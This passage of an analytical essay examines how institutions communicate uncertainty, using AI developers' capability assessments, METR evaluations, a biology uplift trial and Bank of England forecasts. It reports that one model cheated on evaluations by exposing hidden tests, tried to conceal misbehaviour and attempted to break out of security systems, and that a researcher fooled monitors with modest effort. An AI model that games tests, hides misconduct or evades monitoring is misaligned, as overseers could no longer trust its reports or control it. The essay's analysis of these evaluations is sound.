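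The last comparison probably favors the new model, because the testers had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could set such people back by months.

OpenAI justified the higher rating by saying that its models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements could together push a model past it even if each looked minor. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could pass the threshold without ever seeing a large change.

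OpenAI's phrase "no definitive evidence" is as vague as the tobacco companies' "no proof", but OpenAI added safeguards even though it was unsure what its model could do. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said "we can't say for sure" but thought releasing the model without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 the following month, so readers could not tell whether the evidence had become stronger. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), also left out some of the doubt by stating the risk as a fact, though the article begins by saying only that the model "might" raise the risk.

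### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's highest level of cyber ability is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its wording became firmer over four weeks.

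| Date | OpenAI's wording about the Critical level |
|---|---|
| 7 August | "we cannot rule out" it |
| 18 August | "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" it |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" it |
| 3 September | "our first model to reach" it |

The wording comes, in order, from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview* (all 2026).

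OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training and testing. Waiting for proof would have delayed these steps by most of a month.

By September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of the protected part of a web browser and took full control of an operating system.

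This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but readers can't easily check it against the definition. OpenAI describes success against a browser and an operating system, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems. The threshold also includes the phrase "without human intervention", which an OpenAI research executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) paraphrased as "without a person guiding each step", wording that could allow occasional human help. OpenAI may have further results that it can't publish without helping attackers, and wrongly concluding that the model meets the threshold would at least have led to more protection.

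### Did the decisions need a probability?

"Cannot rule out" excludes only probabilities close to zero. A careful speaker could use it at 2%, 60% or even 95%. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) paraphrased it as "may", which is fair but just as vague. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer "confidently rule out" dangerous help from Opus 4, but readers still have to guess whether "confidently" meant 95% or 99.9%.

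Anthropic didn't need a precise probability of harm to decide on its safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan gives the example of a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, making a far more destructive weapon. The safeguards' filters would use a moderate amount of extra computing power and block some harmless requests. If the loss they would prevent is 1,000 times as large as these drawbacks, the safeguards are worth having at any probability above 0.1%, so the company should make the same choice at 2% as at 60%.

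Other people need a figure because their thresholds differ. A hospital that heard about Astra on 7 August might have considered paying for urgent repairs to its software. If the repairs were worthwhile only when the chance that the model was Critical exceeded 20%, "cannot rule out" would not have helped it decide. Even if OpenAI had no sound basis for a number one day after getting the results, it could have said whether it thought the model was more likely than not to be Critical.

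It is also impossible to check how often such warnings prove right. Of the three cases here, only Astra's was later answered, and the answer came from OpenAI itself. If developers say "cannot rule out" about every new model, the phrase will no longer distinguish the more dangerous models from the rest.

The precaution also covers only part of the decision. Both companies assumed the worse case when they classified their models, but released them because they judged the safeguards good enough. OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That claim also rests on uncertain facts, and if it is wrong, there will be too little protection.

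OpenAI published some figures to support this claim. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences, such as separate filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts. The refusal rate alone therefore isn't enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

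### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Before OpenAI announced anything about Astra, the research organisation METR had tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it slipped code into a partial submission to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, one for each way of treating these attempts.

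| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of counting the cheating attempts could mislead. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to finish the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes may overstate its ability, because a trick that exposes a test's answers doesn't help with work that has no answer key. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a very capable model. This is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

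The intervals account for chance but not for the choice between treatments, so someone who read only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would think METR knew far more than it did. METR printed all three figures instead of an average, which would have hidden this problem, and said that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

METR still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. A decision that depends on whether a model can fully automate AI research doesn't need an exact time horizon. But OpenAI had supplied the other scores, so the conclusion was less independent than METR's own measurements.

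METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This resembles the reasoning about Iraq, where analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. METR partly avoids this mistake by saying that deep access to a developer's internal systems would provide useful evidence.

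Astra soon produced the kind of result that METR had described. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Even if it did not, zero attempts in 100 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 tests with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

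### "No significant difference" in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether AI helps novices. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that laboratories often use. They randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet and half to use leading AI models as well, with the models' safety filters switched off.

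The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This doesn't show that AI had no effect, because the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Only nine people finished, so a couple of lucky or unlucky participants could have reversed the result.

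Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect of that size.

The researchers then fitted a model to the results of all five tasks, including the easier ones that many people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any benefit was 85.5%. People in the AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

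That analysis deserves less confidence than a planned one, because Hong and colleagues chose the model after seeing how few people had finished. The interval also includes 1, which means no effect. And "1.42 times" refers to a typical single task, not to the whole sequence, for which the model's estimate was 1.32. A fair summary might be:

> Few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so the trial can't show whether AI affected how many did. On the separate tasks, AI probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all. It is unlikely to have multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

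The models available in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra safeguards only a month earlier. The trial could not exclude a doubling of success, so its result does not prove that this caution was unnecessary. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result to estimate the worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training with AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models and more practised users might do better.

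Even if better data showed that the true figure was exactly 1.42, the companies would still have to decide whether that is "significant" or "meaningful" help, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this.

### "Very low" and "low" risk

Anthropic has since come to rely less on thresholds. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of one of the company's system cards. This makes the wording of those assessments more important.

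One of the ratings concerns alignment risk, the danger that a model will cause serious harm by acting against its developer's wishes, without anyone misusing it. In February, Anthropic called the closely related risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The summary of the July card for Opus 5 also gives a rating of "very low". The blogger thezvi quotes a fuller version in *Claude Opus 5*, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (an earlier Anthropic model).

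So the risk can rise while the label stays the same. The added comparisons are useful because they show the direction of the change, though not its size. If a later card moved from "very low" to "low", readers would know that Anthropic thought the risk had grown, but not whether it had gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 or to 1 in 100.

The summary of the Opus 5 card gives no probability for "very low". Many people would call both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance very low, but for a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the first means 1,000 deaths on average and the second means one. Readers also need to know whether a rating applies to one model or to all of them together, and over how many years. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". Comparing that "low" with the "very low"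 for Opus 5 would be a mistake, because the May statement covers more kinds of danger than alignment risk.

Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 mainly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which already had a "very low" rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and tests had found no worrying new behaviour. This is an efficient way to assess a minor upgrade, but an error in the earlier rating would carry over to the new one, much as one doubtful judgement supported another in the Iraq estimate.

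Anthropic publishes the reasoning behind its ratings. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about sabotage into claims that readers can examine separately, starting with what to expect based on experience with earlier models, followed by the results of alignment tests. This serves some of the same purpose as the IPCC's traceable accounts.

Anthropic could give a broad range, such as "below 1 in 1,000 over the next year", from which readers could learn which risks the company considers acceptable without being misled about precision. It could fairly object to giving an exact percentage, because it has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate one.

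### Who checks the developers

Critics object that the companies that profit from these models also decide how dangerous they are. Anthropic says that it ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself. After the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its decision and whether developers' biology tests measure the risk of an amateur making a weapon. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by a writer whose website analyses developers' safety claims, says that a claim to have met OpenAI's standard for protecting its models from theft is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

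The developers can fairly reply that their precautionary ratings went against their commercial interest, since stricter safeguards cost money and annoy customers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the "High" rating without definitive evidence. Anthropic also says it withheld details of the attacks it worries about most because publishing them might encourage people to attempt them.

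Commercial interest gives more reason to trust an AI developer's warnings than its reassurances. A company gains little from exaggerating a danger that will slow its own release, though it may benefit from the attention. It gains much more from concluding that its safeguards are sufficient or that a risk is very low, so outside checks are most valuable for those claims.

Outside groups already do some checking. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. In another exercise, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitoring systems with modest effort. METR added that monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find it very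 hard to do the same.

These reviewers depend on the companies for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the test. METR says the staff were checking for trade secrets, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If companies used such rights to stop unfavourable reviews, readers would see only the favourable ones.

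## Choosing a format for mixed evidence

METR published three time horizons for one AI model because a single average would have hidden why they differed. The US intelligence agencies listed their separate positions on the origin of COVID-19. In both cases, readers could see the disagreement but had no single figure to act on. The table compares six formats for reporting good evidence that points in different directions.

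| Format | What it can express | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | How likely the claim is | Whether the evidence is scarce or divided |
| Range | How far off an estimate might be | Whether the experts cluster at the two ends |
| Defined word, such as "likely" | Roughly how likely the claim is | Differences within the word's band |
| Evidence grade | How far to trust the evidence | How large an effect is |
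| Separate positions | Who disagrees, and why | One figure for a decision |
| Scenarios | How events could unfold, and how to respond | How likely each one is |

A defined word works only if readers know whose definition applies. "Likely" starts at 55% in Directive 203 and at 66% on the IPCC's scale. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics proposes that laboratories call a gene variant "likely pathogenic" when they are more than 90% certain that it causes disease, though laboratories have no firm numerical basis for working out that certainty.

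Evidence grades cause a different confusion, because readers can mistake strong evidence for a large effect. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it considers the evidence for each equally convincing. Cigarettes are far more dangerous, but the category doesn't show that. Unlike the IPCC's ratings, GRADE's single rating can't show disagreement separately from weak evidence.

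### How two findings can nearly cancel out

Suppose a council needs to know whether the main cables of a suspension bridge have corroded inside their casing. Engineers have found such corrosion on about half of the bridges of the same age and design, so the starting probability is about 50%.

An acoustic survey then picks up the sound of breaking wires. Such surveys pick up this sound on 80% of bridges with corroded cables and 20% of bridges with uncorroded ones, so the finding is four times as likely if the cables are corroded. But strain sensors detect no unusual stretching. They detect none on 75% of bridges with uncorroded cables and 25% of bridges with corroded ones, so that finding is three times as likely if the cables are uncorroded.

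Van der Bles and colleagues explain how to combine such findings. Start with the odds before the evidence came in, then multiply by the ratio for each independent finding. Researchers used this method on a skeleton from under a car park in Leicester, and put the probability that it was King Richard III at more than 99.999%. For the bridge, the result is

1 × 4 × ⅓ = 4/3,

or odds of 4 to 3 in favour of corrosion, which is a probability of 57%.

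The resulting 57% is close to the 50% the council started with, although the council now has two informative surveys. If it publishes only "57%", readers will not know that the surveys conflict, or how much the figure depends on each one. The probability would fall to 25% if the acoustic equipment turned out to be faulty, and rise to 80% if the sensors did.

Much stronger evidence can produce the same figure. With ratios of 40 and 30 instead of 4 and 3, the answer is still 57%, but discarding one finding would move it to 3% or 98%.

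The multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent. If the same cold spell set off the acoustic equipment and kept the cables from stretching, the engineers would first have to work out how the weather affected both findings together. The 80% and 20% are also estimates, and if they come from a few old bridges, the 57% could be far off.

### When to average the experts

Now suppose two teams of engineers study all the evidence. One puts the chance of corrosion at 90% and the other at 10%. As with the forecaster's two computer models, the average is 50%, which neither team believes.

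Barack Obama described a similar problem in a 2011 documentary that van der Bles and colleagues quote. Some intelligence officers thought there was a 30% or 40% chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and others said 80% or 90%. Obama then told the meeting that "this is basically 50–50". The midpoint between the two groups is nearer 60%, so he may have leaned towards the sceptics or meant that nobody knew. He ordered the raid, and if he thought it was worth the risk even at 30%, the disagreement made no difference to his decision.

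Averaging is right for someone who must act now and has no reason to trust one team more than the other. Suppose protecting the bridge costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100 if the cables are corroded. Doing nothing would lose 90 on average if the first team is right and 10 if the second is. With equal weight on each team, the expected loss is 50, the same as the averaged probability gives. This is more than the 40 that protection costs, so the council should protect the bridge.

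The averaged forecast also does better on the Brier score than picking a team at random. If the cables are corroded, the teams score 0.01 and 0.81, so a random pick scores 0.41 on average, while the averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Both results are the same if the cables are sound. Because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately, averaging two different forecasts always gives a better expected score than choosing between them at random. But if the council can tell which team is better, averaging doesn't improve on using that team's forecast.

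The disagreement also matters if the council can wait. Suppose a test could show which team's probability to trust before the council has to decide whether to pay for protection. If the answer is 90%, the council pays the 40. If it is 10%, the council does nothing and loses 10 on average. The test lowers the expected cost from 40 to 25, so it is worth paying up to 15 for. A reader given only "50%" would not know to look for such a test, because that figure doesn't show that the teams disagree.

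Averaging two teams' estimates is sometimes the wrong calculation. If each team has an independent finding that alone would raise the chance of corrosion from 50% to 80%, the findings together imply odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while the average is still 80%. If one team counts any rust as corrosion and the other counts only broken wires, the average combines answers to two different questions.

The case for giving decision-makers one number is strongest when they have little time. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a preprint from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, argues that intelligence customers need a single usable probability. Analysts would start from the base rate and move further towards their own estimate the more confident they are in the evidence. For example, with a base rate of 20% and an analyst's estimate of 70%, moving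 halfway gives 45%.

This would restrain an analyst who has a vivid story and weak evidence. But if the analyst then writes "45%, with low confidence", readers may discount the figure for a weakness it already reflects. They also can't recover the 20% and the 70% from it. The analyst could prevent both problems by printing the two starting figures beside the result.

### The argument over numbers

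The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for officials' habit of publishing exact forecasts without indicating how wrong they might be. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Policy Analysis*, he proposes two formats for the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. The office could publish a low figure and a high one, with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the low figure and a 10% chance that it exceeds the high one. Or it could publish a fan chart like the Bank of England's, in which the shaded bands around a forecast widen for later dates.

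Recht (2026), a computer scientist who teaches a course on forecasting, replies in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* that most uncertainty can't be quantified. A statement such as "there is a 95% chance that growth will be between 0% and 7%" depends on modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. He also doubts that an interval for economic growth helps people make decisions as a chance of rain helps them decide whether to take an umbrella.

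Recht wants more than bare point forecasts. He thinks people want to know what to do if the forecaster's story is wrong, and that a fuller description of the uncertainty, mostly in words, would help them prepare. He complains that forecasters who switch to probabilities "can't be wrong". That is true of a single forecast, but a long record of forecasts can show that their intervals were too narrow.

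### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England's record can be used to test both positions. The Bank has published fan charts of its inflation forecasts since the 1990s, and it issues new forecasts every quarter. Actual inflation should fall inside the fan 90 times in 100.

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, some of whom work at the Bank, found in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (2025) that the fan charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth. A statistical method did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

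Extreme outcomes mattered in late 2022, when inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of this error to later rises in energy prices and most of the rest to other global causes. A fan that covers 90 outcomes in 100 allows for a miss like this, but it doesn't show how large the miss could be or what might cause it.

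The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. It published his review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), in April 2024. Bernanke found that forecasts at other central banks had worsened by a similar amount, so he did not put most of the blame on the Bank, but he recommended eliminating the fan charts.

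He objected mainly to how the Committee drew the fan charts. The Committee started with the size of its past errors, which he thought defensible, and then widened or tilted the fan by judgement, with "little or no explicit grounding in data". He thought this gave a false sense of precision. The Committee also adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without properly linking them, although a shock to one would affect the others. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed said the charts did little to inform the public.

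Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its record of past errors, a written account of the risks, and scenarios. A scenario is a forecast that depends on a stated assumption, such as energy prices staying high. The Committee could use one to see how much damage a risk would do and whether to set interest rates a little higher to guard against it. It could also check how a policy would turn out if one of the Committee's beliefs about the economy were wrong, which is close to what Recht asks for.

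Scenarios would also make it harder to mistake an assumption for a prediction. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, partly because its rules required it to assume no new government help with household energy bills, even though hardly anyone expected the government to do nothing.

### What the Bank has published since

The Bank of England (2024) said it was "committed to action on all 12" of Bernanke's recommendations. It has adopted scenarios but kept the fan charts in a reduced form. Their width now depends only on past errors, and the Committee no longer tilts them to show which way it thinks the risks lie.

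War in the Middle East strained the new approach in 2026. In April, with energy prices rising sharply, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Inflation rose to a little over 3½% in two of them and passed 6% in the third. In the speech *Central reservations*, Committee member Taylor says that the Bank had last omitted a central forecast in May 2020 and that the reaction was mostly positive.

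The *Monetary Policy Report* for July again included a central forecast, in which inflation would peak at 3.2% around the end of the year, with the risks "tilted to the upside". After energy prices rose again, the Bank used the *Monetary Policy Report* for November to forecast a peak of about 5% in mid-2027 and present the scenarios below.

| November 2026 forecast | Inflation, end of 2027 | Inflation, end of 2028 |
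|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Energy prices rise further and stay high | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Demand weakens | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The new peak is within the range of April's scenarios and well above July's central forecast. July's warning about upward risks had the direction right, but readers could not tell from it whether to prepare for 3.5% or 5%. This only compares forecasts, since nobody yet knows what inflation will be in 2027.

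The Bank did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 1.5 points above the central figure in one scenario and 0.4 points below it in the other. The larger gap on the high side reflects only the assumptions the Bank chose, and does not show that high inflation is the greater risk. The Bank of England's *Making scenarios add up* explains that it is hard to judge how extreme a scenario is without a sense of the overall risks, and recommends using probability distributions alongside scenarios.

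Manski's proposal therefore works best for errors of the usual size. A builder who would lose money on a two-year contract if inflation passed 6% needs to know the chance of that, and can estimate it roughly from a fan chart but not from a set of scenarios. Recht overlooks such people when he doubts that intervals affect decisions, but he is right about larger errors. The Bank sets the width of its fans from past errors and leaves out the pandemic because it was exceptional. The 90% figure therefore applies only if nothing comparable happens, and no one can calculate the chance of such an event from the Bank's forecasting record.

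### A statement in six parts

An institution can combine several formats from the first table in a short statement, since no single format does everything. The statement needs to include the claim, its likelihood, the quality of the evidence, the strongest findings on each side, what would change the institution's view, and the decision and the reason for it. The council with the suspension bridge might write the following.

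| Part | The council's statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main cables have corroded enough to need repair. |
| Likelihood | About 57%, or slightly more likely than not. |
| Quality of the evidence | Good but divided. Separate teams carried out two reliable surveys, and the results point in opposite directions. |
| Strongest findings each way | For: an acoustic survey picked up breaking wires, which is four times as likely if the cables are corroded. Against: sensors found no unusual stretching, which is three times as likely if they are sound. |
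| What would change our view | Engineers will open the casing in two places by 14 June. If they find no corrosion, the likelihood will fall to about 5% and we will lift the ban below. If they find it, we will start repairs. |
| Decision and reason | We are banning lorries until then. The detour costs little compared with a cable failure, and we would do the same if the likelihood were only 10%. |

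The last row lets the council admit that its evidence is divided without seeming to have decided at random. A haulier who objects to the ban can also see what to dispute. Showing that the detour costs ten times what the council assumed might change the decision, but showing that the chance is 40% rather than 57% wouldn't.

An overconfident council would write something shorter:

> The bridge's cables are corroded. We have banned lorries to prevent a collapse.

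By the council's figures, there is a 43% chance that the cables don't need repair. If the engineers find them sound, the council will have announced a danger that did not exist, and drivers may pay less attention to its next warning. In the experiment with an imaginary vaccine, people lost more trust in the speaker who made the firmer claim.

An evasive council might write this:

> Recent inspections have raised some potential concerns about the bridge. Its condition remains uncertain, and we are monitoring the situation closely. Drivers of heavy vehicles may wish to consider other routes.

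Nothing the engineers find could prove this statement wrong, because it fits a 1% chance of corrosion as well as a 99% chance. Hauliers don't learn when to expect more information. The council has also left the decision to lorry drivers, who know much less about the cables than it does.

### Keeping a record

The council can check its statements later only if it decides beforehand what would make them true. "Enough to need repair" could mean a few rusty wires or hundreds of broken ones. The engineers should define how much damage requires repair before they open the casing, because afterwards everyone will have a reason to prefer one definition.

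The log should contain the statement as published, the date, the evidence available then and, eventually, the result. If the likelihood changes, the council should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. It should also log the bridges it judged safe and inspect some of those, just as an organisation has to check some of an AI agent's confident reports.

When a forecast depends on an assumption, the log should record that assumption too. When the Bank's staff evaluate old forecasts, they separate errors in their own analysis from errors caused by the assumptions and by later shocks. They also compare each forecast with alternatives that used only the data available at the time. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools, and the Bank has published its code so that outsiders can check the work.

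The exercise has shown that the Bank has predicted too much unemployment since 2015, and that its medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022. But none of the alternatives would have been more accurate overall in the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also found that the inflation forecasts were accurate compared with standard benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

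Although the Bank did no worse than others, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that it reacted too slowly. Its errors were large, growing and in the same direction, and they contained enough information to improve the next forecast. If misses were independent and equally likely either way, five in a row would fall on the same side only one time in 16. An institution that keeps a log can decide in advance how many misses in a row on the same side should make it re-examine its methods.

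The council should review its decision separately from the probability it stated. Even if the cables prove sound, the ban was reasonable at any likelihood above 10%, provided the council had judged the costs correctly. Checking whether its probabilities are well calibrated takes many more cases. A council that issues ten such statements a year would need a decade to collect a hundred, so several councils might do better to pool their records.

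### Time and readability

All this takes work. Bernanke reports that the Bank of England's staff start on each quarterly forecast about six weeks before the meeting, so forecasting takes up nearly half the year. They were so busy producing forecasts that they had neglected the software and models behind them, and he warned that the Bank would need more resources before it could do everything he recommended.

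A council has fewer economists, or none. An engineer would need perhaps an afternoon to write the six parts for the bridge once the surveys were done, and longer if colleagues disputed the ratios. That time is well spent when a decision is expensive, hard to reverse or likely to end up in court, but it would be wasted on a pothole.

The full statement is well over 100 words long, compared with 13 for the overconfident version, and many people will read only the first line. Bernanke advised the Bank to cut the figures in the summary of its decisions, because they drew too much attention to the central forecast. The council could publish all six parts online and put a short version on the sign at the bridge: "No lorries until at least 14 June. About an even chance that the cables need repair. Engineers are checking."
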